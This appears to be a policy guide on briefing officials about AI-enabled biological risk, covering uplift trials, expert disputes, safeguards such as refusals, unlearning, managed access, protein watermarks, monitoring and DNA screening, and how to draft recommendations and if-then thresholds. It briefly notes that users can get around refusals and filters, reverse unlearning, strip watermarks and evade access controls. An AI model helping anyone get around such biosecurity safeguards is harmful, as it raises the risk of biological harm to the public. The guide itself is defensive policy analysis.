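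Developers and outside evaluators have so far tested the 2026 models mostly on paper or in simulation. Teran reports that Anthropic and OpenAI put their April models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, at equivalent levels of biological risk: the models give meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but not the equivalent of expert help with new catastrophic weapons. According to Anthropic's system card, PhD biologists wrote protocols that scored significantly higher with AI than with the internet alone (0.64 versus 0.37 out of 1), but none of their plans was fully viable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biology.

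In its trial of Beam, Reflection compared novices using Beam with a group using Kimi K3, a model that people could already use, instead of a group using a search engine. This is a sensible way to judge what one more release adds. But a series of models could each add little to the last one and still add a lot together, so officials also need the comparison with no AI.

Papers from 2024 on 2022 models were shaping policy in 2025, according to a complaint at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. This lag arises because researchers need time to design a study, get ethical approval, recruit people, analyse results and publish them, and developers keep releasing models meanwhile. According to an account by one of its organisers, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched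 four new frontier models while it was running. The results came out six months after the last session, and the reanalysis almost nine months after that.

Quick tests avoid the delay but cover less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was too little time for an eight-week laboratory trial. The METR account proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

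A convenor can easily print three dates beside every finding: when the model was released, when it was tested and when the result was published. Participants can then see which findings are about models that nobody uses any more.

### What the National Academies found

Trials with chatbots reveal little about biological AI tools. The best-known assessment of those tools is still the 2025 National Academies report. Its expert committee excluded chatbots and found hardly any experiments on the misuse of biological tools, so it relied on published research and presentations by scientists. It assessed what AI adds to the usual design cycle for three design problems of increasing difficulty. The committee was judging capability, and for a full risk assessment it referred readers to a 2018 framework that also covers what an attacker would need and how well others could limit the damage.

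Designing a single molecule was the easiest problem. Existing tools could design molecules, including toxins, but the committee expected any harm from a toxin to stay local. Making an existing pathogen more virulent was harder. Tools could model a few specific traits but not the many interactions that make a virus dangerous. Designing a virus from scratch was the hardest problem, and the committee found no tool that could do it and no known dataset that could train one.

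Most of these limits came from the available data. Protein models learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and structures are what these models have to predict. For the virus that causes COVID-19, scientists have deposited more than 15 million genomes, but a National Academies committee points out that they have measured traits such as escape from antibodies for only a small fraction of them. A model can't easily learn from sequences alone which changes affect those traits. The committee therefore advised agencies to treat new datasets as an early warning and to set if-then thresholds for when those datasets should trigger a review.

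The finding on viruses became outdated soonest, because of the AI-written bacteriophages. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, adds that the 16 that worked came from 302 attempts, about one in 19, even after the team had tuned and filtered the model for that one virus. The committee's narrower conclusion, that AI tools could not design transmissible agents with pandemic potential, has held up better. Yet the blog post *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (February 2026) repeats the broad finding in the present tense and doesn't mention the bacteriophages. Someone writing a background paper could easily copy the error.

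The data limits have lasted longer, though experts dispute how much they matter. Some of the 21 people interviewed for the winter scan thought existing data would be enough for a clever enough model, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete for major advances. In her spring scan, Teran still calls data a critical bottleneck and adds that companies are building private datasets to get around it. Private datasets weaken the committee's early-warning idea, because an agency can't watch for a dataset it doesn't know exists.

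Physical production is also slowly changing. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built the lab, prepared its reagents and fixed some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The committee was right that production is a bottleneck, but a briefing should no longer assume that AI has no effect on it.

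### Is the risk overstated or understated?

People who think the risk is overstated can make a strong case from the Active Site trial, because participants had so much help. They were given a working laboratory, materials, unfiltered chatbots and eight weeks of paid time. Nobody had to buy equipment, avoid suspicion or join the separate steps into one project. Even so, only nine of 153 finished the core tasks, and those with AI did no better than those without. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they had been too alarmed. Similarly, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that working scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less at the bench. Sceptics can also cite the point from the Livermore workshop that very few terrorist groups want biological weapons.

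Those who think the risk is understated reply that the trial measured the wrong models and perhaps the wrong people. The chatbots gave bad advice that newer ones don't give, and the novices used them poorly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor thing to rely on for security. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that the organisers had expected to be hard. (This is awkward for claims of uplift, though, since those novices managed it without a chatbot.)

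Trained people may also gain more from AI than novices do, or gain in ways that matter more. Chan and colleagues suggest that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. There is also some evidence from real use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant dual-use research and routinely getting around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attack.

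The sceptics have the better evidence on novices using the chatbots of 2025. That conclusion can't safely be extended to 2026, because the reanalysis found a cause of failure that better models can remove. Neither side has a good laboratory trial of trained users, which seems the more serious gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they added stronger safeguards to their models because they could not rule out a danger, and officials should not take this to mean that the companies had found one.

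### Putting the disagreement in front of officials

Officials can do more with a briefing that lists the assumptions behind each camp's view, and the evidence that would change it, than with one that averages the two views into "moderate risk."

| Assumption | What follows | Evidence so far | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is the main obstacle | Chatbots add little for novices | Nine of 153 finished the core tasks | Many more finishing with 2026 models |
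| Wrong advice was a large obstacle | Uplift grows as models improve | 31 of 60 had an unworkable plan | No improvement in a repeat trial |
| Trained users matter most | Novice trials understate the risk | Written tests; five disrupted cases | A laboratory trial with biologists |
| Hardly anyone intends an attack | Capability alone overstates the risk | Very few past cases | Intelligence about intent |

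Estimates should be given as ranges, with their conditions stated. For the Active Site trial, a usable sentence would be "For novices working alone in a supplied laboratory with mid-2025 chatbots, the best estimate is 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, and anything from 0.7 to 2.6 is plausible." Percentages should be given with their counts. For example, the 61.5% of potentially dangerous biological AI tools that are fully open source are eight tools out of 13, which is still worrying, but the count makes clear how few tools the percentage is based on.

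Estimates of how much uplift increases actual danger should be listed separately from estimates of uplift itself. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is considered opinion and should be labeled as opinion, as should surveys of belief. In one survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines views about current danger with forecasts.

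Before presenting a trial, a convenor can borrow a technique from the forecasters and ask participants to write down privately what they expect it to have found, then show them the result and ask them to estimate the risk again. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents' estimates fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. People may also converge because they dislike standing out, so the briefing should report the spread of estimates before and after, and include the reasons of anyone who stayed far from the rest.

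Evidence that is too hazardous to publish should go in a protected version of the briefing, alongside the public one. The two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside their group, and OpenAI published only their overall verdict. This keeps dangerous ideas from the public, but it also means readers have to trust a company's account of its own product. Besides the verdict, a public version can safely include who did the testing, who paid them, which model they used and with which safeguards, how long they had, what they were trying to find out, and how confident they are. The prompts, the model's answers and the biological details belong in the protected version.

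The public and protected versions should reach the same conclusion. If the protected version is more alarming, the public one should state that undisclosed evidence raised the estimate and name the office that reviewed that evidence. At least one reader of the protected version should be a sceptic with no stake in the result, because otherwise only the people who find a threat can check it.

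## Choosing which safeguards to recommend

Experts who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on remedies. Participants at the Washington roundtable broadly favoured several layers of defence. To choose among them, an official with a limited budget needs to know how each layer works, how it has performed in tests, how much it burdens legitimate researchers, and whether it still works once a developer has published the model's weights.

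Open release rules out many safeguards because the developer loses control of the model. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) concludes that the most robust measures for an open model are likely to be those the developer takes before release.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers of a general-purpose model can use classifiers or keyword filters to remove material such as detailed protocols for altering pathogens from the training text. Developers of a biological AI tool can leave certain kinds of sequence out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced general-purpose models, reports that data filtering is becoming more common for biological tools. It also warns that a model may infer dangerous information from a combination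 of harmless data.

Filtering can make a model less useful to researchers, since a model that knows little about viruses is little help in designing vaccines. Data is also hard to restrict. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) notes that pathogen genomes are already widely available and that scientists need them for vaccines and outbreak surveillance. Controls are more practical for data that is still in private hands. The National Academies found that genomes are plentiful but measurements of how each genetic change affects a virus are scarce, so an official who can protect only one kind of data should probably choose new measurements of dangerous traits.

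The gaps that filtering leaves in an open model's knowledge remain after release, but users can try to fill them with further training. Rivera considers filtering much less effective than access controls on data, especially when the weights are open. Filtering may still deter people who lack the data, skill or computing power to retrain a model.

With unlearning, a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. This is cheaper than retraining it from scratch, but the Frontier Model Forum says that users may be able to reverse it "with relatively modest effort". A developer should not rely on unlearning alone to make an open model safe.

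### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals and rewarding answers that people or another model judge acceptable. A filter is separate software, often a second model, that reads the user's request and the chatbot's answer and can block either. The novices in the Active Site trial used chatbots without such filters, so the trial measured what the models could do, which may be more than the public could get.

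Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Determined users can sometimes get around both refusals and filters, but how often is hard to say because companies test their safeguards in different ways. GovAI published a report in June 2026 on moving towards a common standard for these tests.

The main drawback for researchers is false alarms. Suppose users send a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked questions is dangerous. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare. Many of the people blocked will be virologists and vaccine researchers, because their questions look most like the dangerous ones.

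A filter on a biological AI tool has to assess molecules instead of sentences, and it is often unclear what a dangerous molecule looks like. The Frontier Model Forum describes both refusals and filters for these tools as only theoretical so far. Neither works well after a model is openly released, because users can train the refusals away and the developer's filter doesn't come with the weights.

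### Managed access

Under managed access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can verify who the users are, limit what they can do and close their accounts. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model.

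Managed access suits a company that already has accounts, servers and security staff. Rivera argues that it would be too expensive for the university groups that build many biological AI tools, and that it would stop other scientists from improving those tools. Developers also lack a clear idea of which threats they should guard against. For these reasons, Rivera thinks managed access is probably inappropriate for current biological tools, though future ones may justify it. Rivera suggests that US national laboratories could host the riskiest tools. An official who wants universities to adopt managed access should write the rule and also budget for hosting.

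Identity checks also exclude some legitimate users and miss people with stolen credentials. And managed access is by definition incompatible with open release.

### Watermarks on designed proteins

A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. Design software adds one to a protein by slightly changing its choice of amino acids. This is difficult because tiny changes to a protein's structure can ruin its function, as *FoldMark* (2024) explains. FoldMark was an early method that could embed a code of up to 32 bits, enough for about four billion labels, so in principle it could identify the user who made a design.

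Google DeepMind announced a newer family of methods on 30 September 2026 (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *SynthID Bio*). The company made watermarked proteins that bind to three targets and compared them with unmarked ones in the laboratory. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* that the watermarked proteins performed as well as the unmarked ones. Watermarking therefore seems to hinder research little, although three targets are few and scientists also design proteins for purposes other than binding.

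NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how a DNA supplier could use a watermark. Suppose a supplier receives an order for a protein unlike anything in its database. If the protein carries a watermark from a design tool with good safeguards, the supplier has some reason to think it is safe. The supplier can learn very little from a missing watermark, because natural proteins and designs from other tools don't have one.

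Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* quotes experts who warn that the same AI technologies can remove watermarks. Removal defeats a watermark meant to trace a design to its maker. It does less damage to a watermark used to vouch for a design, since the person who removes it only loses the supplier's trust, and forgery would be a bigger problem than removal for this kind of watermark.

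Watermarks may partly survive the open release of a model. 凤凰网's *生物安全领域里程碑* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that DeepMind built a watermark into the weights of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, so that the mark appears no matter who runs the model. This watermark marks predicted structures, which helps keep scientific databases accurate, but a DNA supplier receives only a sequence, so it would not see this mark. Someone with the weights could presumably try to train the watermark out.

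### Monitoring use

Monitoring can identify a user whose questions look harmless one by one but worrying together, because it tracks patterns in the user's activity over weeks or months. A filter checks only one exchange at a time.

The five cases that Anthropic disrupted are the best public evidence that monitoring finds something. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users had hidden their countries. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar users it missed.

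Monitoring somewhat reduces researchers' privacy and may bring suspicion on a scientist whose project is unusual but legitimate. It is more useful when organisations share what they see. For example, an AI company may notice odd questions and a DNA supplier may notice an odd order, neither of which would be alarming alone. RAND's August 2026 report on safeguards recommends pooling such signs, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Once a model is openly released, its developer can't monitor how people use it, but DNA suppliers can still monitor orders.

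### Physical production and preparedness

In synthesis screening, a DNA supplier compares each order with a list of sequences of concern and checks the customer. Because screening comes after the design stage, its effectiveness does not depend on whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or no AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends measures at points throughout the process because pathogens and toxins can cause harm without AI.

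Screening is weak because it relies on a list of known threats, as analysts noted of the Senate bill. ScholarPeer describes a test in which researchers used open protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably catch, then patched the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says the problem will grow if novel organisms become relatively easy to design, which it considers well beyond current AI. Screening also causes delays and paperwork for laboratories, particularly when they work on pathogens.

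If prevention fails, preparedness measures help detect the outbreak, identify its cause, produce tests, drugs and vaccines, and work out who was responsible. After a public meeting on AI in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its technology priorities and called for investment in most of these areas. Preparedness also helps against natural outbreaks and brings researchers funding instead of restrictions. However, it can't protect the first people infected, and Harvard's Belfer Center judges that US outbreak detection is still too reactive.

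Preparedness might also prevent some attacks. An attacker who expects a quick and effective response has less reason to try. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this deterrence by resilience. It should work better on a government than on a group that wants to kill as many people as it can.

### The case for built-in safeguards, and its critics

*A Call for Built-In Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build safeguards into the biological AI tools themselves, because database screening can miss newly designed molecules and policy lags behind the technology. The article appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, and its 13 authors include the geneticist George Church and two organisers of the NeurIPS workshop.

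They propose six kinds of safeguard:

- watermarks on designed molecules
- training that steers models away from harmful outputs
- unlearning
- resistance to attempts to bypass the model's restrictions
- AI agents that watch for misuse
- cryptographic links between safety screening and the machines that make DNA

Some of these safeguards exist in early form. CRISPR-GPT, an assistant for gene-editing experiments that several of the authors helped build, filters out illegal requests and warns users about hazardous sequences. According to Princeton University, the tool also won't send DNA sequences longer than 20 letters to outside chatbots, because they could identify a person.

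The preprint of *A Call for Built-in Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* (2025) describes the necessary technologies as "largely conceptual and under-developed" and says they could raise costs and reduce performance. It also discloses that three of its authors invented some of the technologies it mentions and that their universities have filed patent applications. The article is best read as a research agenda. A funder could act on it immediately, but several of the six measures are not ready for a regulator to require.

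Feldman and Feldman (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*. Many safeguards at the design stage depend on a computer being able to tell a dangerous protein from a harmless one. To test this, they ran three leading prediction tools on 13 well-documented pairs of viral and human proteins that bind to each other. AlphaFold 3 missed six of the 13, SpatialPPIv2 missed five and AF3Complex missed four, even though many of the pairs were in the tools' training data. All three tools also failed on four variants of the coronavirus spike protein that bind to human cells in laboratory tests. Feldman and Feldman conclude that effort should go into designing, testing and manufacturing treatments quickly once a threat appears.

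The test supports a narrower conclusion than that. Thirteen pairs are a small sample, and none were harmless, so the study can't show how often the tools would raise false alarms. The four variants add little evidence about AlphaFold 3 and SpatialPPIv2, which had already missed the original spike protein. The obvious way to catch all four would be an ordinary search for similar sequences, which Feldman and Feldman agree is good at finding variants of known viruses. The result does count against filtering wholly new proteins by predicting what they bind to, but managed access, account monitoring and refusals by chatbots don't depend on such predictions.

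Response can also be too slow. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, favour building stronger defences but observe that physical infrastructure grows far more slowly than AI capabilities might. A model may design a vaccine in a day, but people still have to test it, make millions of doses and deliver them. Feldman and Feldman still support some prevention, and want to restrict sensitive biological data to certified laboratories and trusted partners.

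None of these arguments deals with accidents, GovAI's main concern. A well-meaning researcher can pass the identity check, get help from the model, receive her DNA and then have an accident, without any of these safeguards doing anything wrong. GovAI therefore proposes four first steps:

- Users of high-risk models should need biosafety certification or similar assurances.
- A central registry should collect reports of AI-related incidents and near misses.
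- Insurers, funders and investors should take biosafety standards into account.
- Automated laboratories should have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment stops for review.

People who prioritise deliberate attacks can reply that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually do less damage. GovAI accepts this and calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence, but says targeted measures against catastrophic misuse are still necessary. It adds that biosafety measures such as near-miss reporting also make unauthorised work easier to notice. However, hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, the groups GovAI worries about most, may find certification hardest to get and could switch to open models that don't require it. Cheap or free certification would reduce that risk.

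### What several layers add up to

Hardly anyone in this debate believes one safeguard is enough. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) cites benchmarks and audits in which each safeguard fell short on its own, and combines data filtering, training, filters and automated attack testing in one system. Officials often ask how much protection such a combination gives.

Suppose that managed access stops 70% of attempts, filters stop 60% of those that remain, and DNA screening stops 80% of what is left. These figures are invented. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

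0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4%

Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 pass the first layer, 120 the second and 24 the third. No layer stops more than 80% of the attempts that reach it, but together the three stop almost 98%.

In practice, layers often share weaknesses. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from a well-funded programme that runs its own model and makes its own DNA, so no layer affects it. When tested separately on all 1,000 attempts, the three layers still stop 70%, 60% and 80% of them. But together they let through all 100 of the programme's attempts, along with about seven of the other 900. That is nearly 11% of the total, more than four times the simple estimate. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past the strongest layer also gets past the other two, and 20% get through.

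In Feldman and Feldman's results, for example, all three prediction tools missed the same three of 13 pairs, or 23%. If the tools had failed independently, all three would have missed the same pair about 5.5% of the time, which is less than one pair in 13. One likely reason for the overlap is that AF3Complex is derived from AlphaFold 3, while SpatialPPIv2 worked from structures that AlphaFold 3 had predicted. Someone who used all three as separate layers would have got much less protection than they would have calculated by multiplying the tools' miss rates.

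The calculation also assumes that a person tries only once. With a 2.4% chance each time, someone who can make 29 independent attempts without consequences has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring matters partly because it can lead to a closed account or an investigation after a failed attempt. When comparing two sets of safeguards, officials should therefore ask how much each layer stops, what the layers have in common, and what happens after one of them blocks somebody.

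### How groups set priorities

RAND and Helena held their workshop in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 22 participants included AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. The organisers divided them into small teams to work on different parts of the problem, such as model capabilities, supply chains and gaps in governance. The teams identified what each proposal would depend on, how it might fail and what trade-offs it would involve.

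Naming how each safeguard could fail helps expose vague proposals, because their failure modes are hard to identify. Protein watermarks, for example, depend on toolmakers adding them and DNA suppliers checking for them, and they fail when a user chooses a tool that doesn't add them. "Strengthen international cooperation" has no such obvious point of failure, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out what it involves. The workshop produced a varied set of proposals with preliminary roadmaps, so an official would still have to decide what to do first.

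Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, went further towards a ranking. They collected earlier proposals, arranged them by the steps someone would take to create a biological threat, and judged each one on projected feasibility and impact. Seven strategies, containing twelve individual measures, came out on top:

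1. unlearning and other ways to remove information from models
2. filters on the inputs and outputs of biological AI tools
3. AI agents for biosecurity
4. bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses
5. enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment
6. better outbreak surveillance and attribution
7. checks on a design's metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis

Five of the twelve measures belong to the first strategy, even though the Frontier Model Forum considers unlearning easy to reverse. Managed access and watermarks are not among the seven. Dettman and colleagues were choosing what to develop, which helps explain these choices. A weak technique with room to improve can deserve research money, while a measure that companies already use may need little development. An official who took the list as advice on what to require now could end up mandating filters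 that barely exist.

RAND's report of August 2026, led by Steph Guerra, begins with six types of attacker, from a lone person or small group with few resources to a state almost as advanced as the United States. It covers only events at least ten times worse than COVID-19. Its nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, block access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. ScholarPeer explains that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can mostly get around such barriers and has to be deterred. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

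| | Attal-Juncqua and colleagues | Dettman and colleagues | RAND, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Parts of the risk chain | Steps towards a biological threat | Six types of attacker |
| Main considerations | Dependencies, failure modes, trade-offs | Feasibility and impact | Whether an attacker can be blocked or deterred |
| Result | A portfolio with preliminary roadmaps | Seven strategies | Nine measures |
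| Most useful for | Finding flaws in a proposal | Deciding what to develop | Matching measures to threats |

All three efforts favour several layers of safeguards, including some outside the model itself, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because some of the same people contributed to more than one. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua worked on both the workshop proceedings and the Dettman review. Guerra worked on the proceedings, led the August report and co-authored Wang and colleagues' article. Some overlap is natural in a small field, and the lists could still be right. For an independent check, a convenor could ask people who had no part in any of them, such as biosafety officers or academic toolmakers.

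The approaches work better in combination. Participants could score each measure separately for each type of attacker, because a single impact score hides differences between them. Managed access, for example, might stop most lone novices but hardly any state programmes. Participants could then score each measure again, assuming that a comparable open model is available. On the evidence so far, screening and preparedness would keep most of their value in that second round, while managed access, filters and monitoring would lose much of theirs. An agency that has to act within a year could therefore sensibly start with screening and preparedness, ask the companies that host the strongest models for managed access and monitoring, and fund research on unlearning and watermarks.

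## Writing recommendations with an owner and a trigger

The recommendation "Start with DNA screening and preparedness" gives an agency its priorities, but an official couldn't carry it out without first finding out which office should act, whether that office has the legal power, and where the money would come from. Dettman and colleagues observed in January 2026 that researchers had done significant work on evaluating the risks, but that practical steps against them remained underdeveloped. Better drafting would fix part of this problem.

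### Six questions for a draft

An official can use a recommendation if it answers six questions:

- Who acts? "The government" is too many people, so the draft should name an office.
- Under what authority? Either the office already has the power or the draft has to ask for it.
- What exactly should the office do? Two readers should picture the same action.
- When, or on what evidence? The draft needs a date, or an observation that starts the clock.
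- How will anyone know whether it happened?
- What will it cost, and who pays?

Scientists tend to know what should happen in a laboratory but not whether an agency can legally order it, so it is worth asking the agency's lawyers before the draft is final.

The National Academies recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute develop a strategy for tracking new biological data and new AI capabilities. The report named these two owners and gave examples of what to track, but it set no deadline, budget, or way to check whether the strategy was ever produced. One of the owners also changed within months, when the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A drafter can guard against such changes by describing the office's function as well as naming it, for example "the Commerce Department unit that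 tests advanced AI models".

### The five options from the Washington roundtable

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists its five policy options twice. The executive summary gives them as commands without saying who should act, such as "Reduce fragmentation in federal AI×Bio governance". The longer version adds an actor to each.

| Option | Who acts, in the menu | What an official could use | What she would have to add |
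|---|---|---|---|
| Test models quickly and repeatedly for uplift | The US government | A clear purpose | An agency, access to the models, a budget |
| Fund long-term research on uplift | Congress | An owner with the power to act | An amount, and an agency to spend it |
| Strengthen DNA synthesis screening | The US government | Some components, such as customer checks and routes for reporting | The rule to change, and who inspects suppliers |
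| Managed access and monitoring | Model developers | A list of measures: graduated access, logging, detection of unusual use | Which capabilities it covers, and what happens if a developer declines |
| Coordinate federal work | The executive branch | Very little | A lead office, and the duties it takes over |

None of the five options has a date, a price or a way to check compliance. The research option is the closest to usable, because Congress has the power to fund research. Coordination is the least usable, because almost everyone can support less fragmentation in general, but agreement gets harder once someone names the office that will lose staff.

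Participants complained that responsibility is scattered across agencies, jurisdictions and companies, so naming "the U.S. government" as the actor may have been honest. When experts can't tell who owns a problem, they can still recommend that a particular person decide who does. "The president's science adviser should assign this task to an agency by 1 March" is a modest request, but people can check whether it was met.

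### Rewriting one option

The menu's testing option is "an ongoing agile AIxBio evaluation and stress-testing program" that measures uplift and brings in biological expertise. The rewrite below is an illustration, and an agency would want to adjust the numbers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the natural owner. It specialises in AI, so drafters should also name a partner with laboratories, such as one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The Commerce Department set the Center up to work through voluntary agreements with developers, so drafters can't assume that it has the power to demand a model. They can ask the Center to publish the names of developers that decline to provide one.

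A recommendation for "agile" testing leaves open which of two kinds of test to use. Quick tests can cover every new model. SecureBio delivered its report 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 20-day limit seems feasible. Laboratory trials are slower and need many participants, about 400 to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%.

Given the cost, one large trial a year seems a better request than two small ones. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, a trial with 400 people would cost about $5 million, and two a year, as one of the trial's organisers proposed, would cost about $10 million. These estimates are probably somewhat high, since some costs don't grow with the number of participants. A drafter who hasn't estimated the cost might ask for two trials a year and receive only enough money for half of one.

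The option could then read:

> Within 90 days of receiving funds, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should begin testing each new frontier model that a developer submits under a voluntary agreement. It should report the results to the developer and the National Security Council within 20 days of getting access to the model. It should also run a controlled laboratory trial with about 400 participants each year with a Department of Energy laboratory. If novices using a new model score at least twice as high on a quick test as novices using only the internet, the Center should start the next trial within 60 days. Every quarter, it should publish which models it tested, how long each test took and which developers declined. Congress should provide $5 million a year for the trial, and the Center should submit a cost estimate for the quick tests within 30 days.

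This version is much easier to attack than the original, because "agile" gave critics no numbers to dispute. A developer may say that 20 days is too short, and a budget official may ask why the trial needs 400 people.

### A menu or a signed consensus

FAS staff drew the five options from the panel discussions and their own later analysis. FAS states that it included them "for discussion purposes" and that participants' attendance did not imply endorsement. It worded all five as things somebody "could" do, while the National Academies committee wrote that agencies "should" act.

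The guest list probably explains much of this. Congressional aides and officials of a national commission can discuss an idea privately, but they can hardly sign a proposal that their own offices may later have to judge. They can attend if the meeting produces a menu of options instead. The convenor also doesn't have to negotiate wording with more than 50 people, and can include ideas that only a few participants like.

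The drawback is that a reader can't tell whether 45 participants favoured managed access or only five. Only FAS has to defend the list, and it didn't rank the options. A signed consensus gives an agency more protection when a court or a hostile committee asks why it acted, because the agency can point to named experts who endorsed the advice. But signatures take time to collect, and members tend to settle on wording that the most reluctant of them can accept.

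A convenor can show officials where to expect resistance, without naming anyone, by holding an anonymous vote on each option at the end of the meeting. The report could then state, for example, that 31 of 50 participants supported an option and that most of the opposition came from industry.

### How an if-then threshold works

Some recommendations depend on things that haven't happened yet. For these, an if-then threshold sets in advance which observation will trigger which action. Public health officials already work this way. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls recommending that they wait. His team had agreed beforehand to act if they saw sustained transmission between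 people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and did not brief the president. If they had found sustained transmission, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

Applying the method to biological AI takes five steps. The invented example here uses bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, so that nobody has to test anything dangerous.

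The definition of a capability should describe a result: "A biological AI tool can design complete virus genomes that work." A definition that names a model or a technique will soon be out of date.

A trigger needs an **observable measure**, which here could be the share of designed bacteriophages that prove viable in the laboratory. In the published experiments with Evo, 16 of 302 designs were viable, or about 5%. Some laws use computing power as a threshold. It is easier to measure but a poor guide to biological tools, because developers can build many of them with modest resources.

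If the experts set the threshold at 50%, they also have to say how many designs to test, because luck plays a large part in small samples. With 20 designs, a tool with a true success rate of 40% will cause a false alarm about a quarter of the time by producing at least ten successes. A tool with a true rate of 60% will fall short of ten about one time in eight. With 100 designs, the 40% tool will reach 50 successes only about 3% of the time.

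Each trigger needs a specified response. For example, within 30 days, the developer moves the tool to managed access and an agency begins a full risk assessment.

Somebody has to prepare the response before the threshold is reached, by drafting the access agreement, finding a host for the tool and reserving the money. The "playbooks" that Shenk and colleagues wrote after RAND's viral exercises are one form of preparation, but they rely partly on proposed capabilities that the government would first have to build, such as better early warning.

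Triggers don't suit measures that take years to build, because a threshold has to give at least as much warning as the response takes to carry out. A trigger works well for changing who may use a model, which can take weeks. But RAND's August 2026 report included measures that would take more than four years to build, and hardly any test result could give that much notice. Experts who want those measures should recommend starting them now. Participants at the Washington roundtable used the term "no-regret" for capacity of this kind, such as systems for detecting anomalies early, because it is useful in many different emergencies.

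### From the National Academies to RAND

The National Academies committee proposed monitoring for a certain capability if a certain dataset appears, and watching for certain outputs if that capability appears. Two of its four examples concern data, such as large collections of virus sequences linked to records of how outbreaks spread. The other two concern models, including any that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. The responses are to evaluate, watch or assess. The committee also wanted thresholds that would activate "risk assessment and mitigation", but it did not specify the mitigation.

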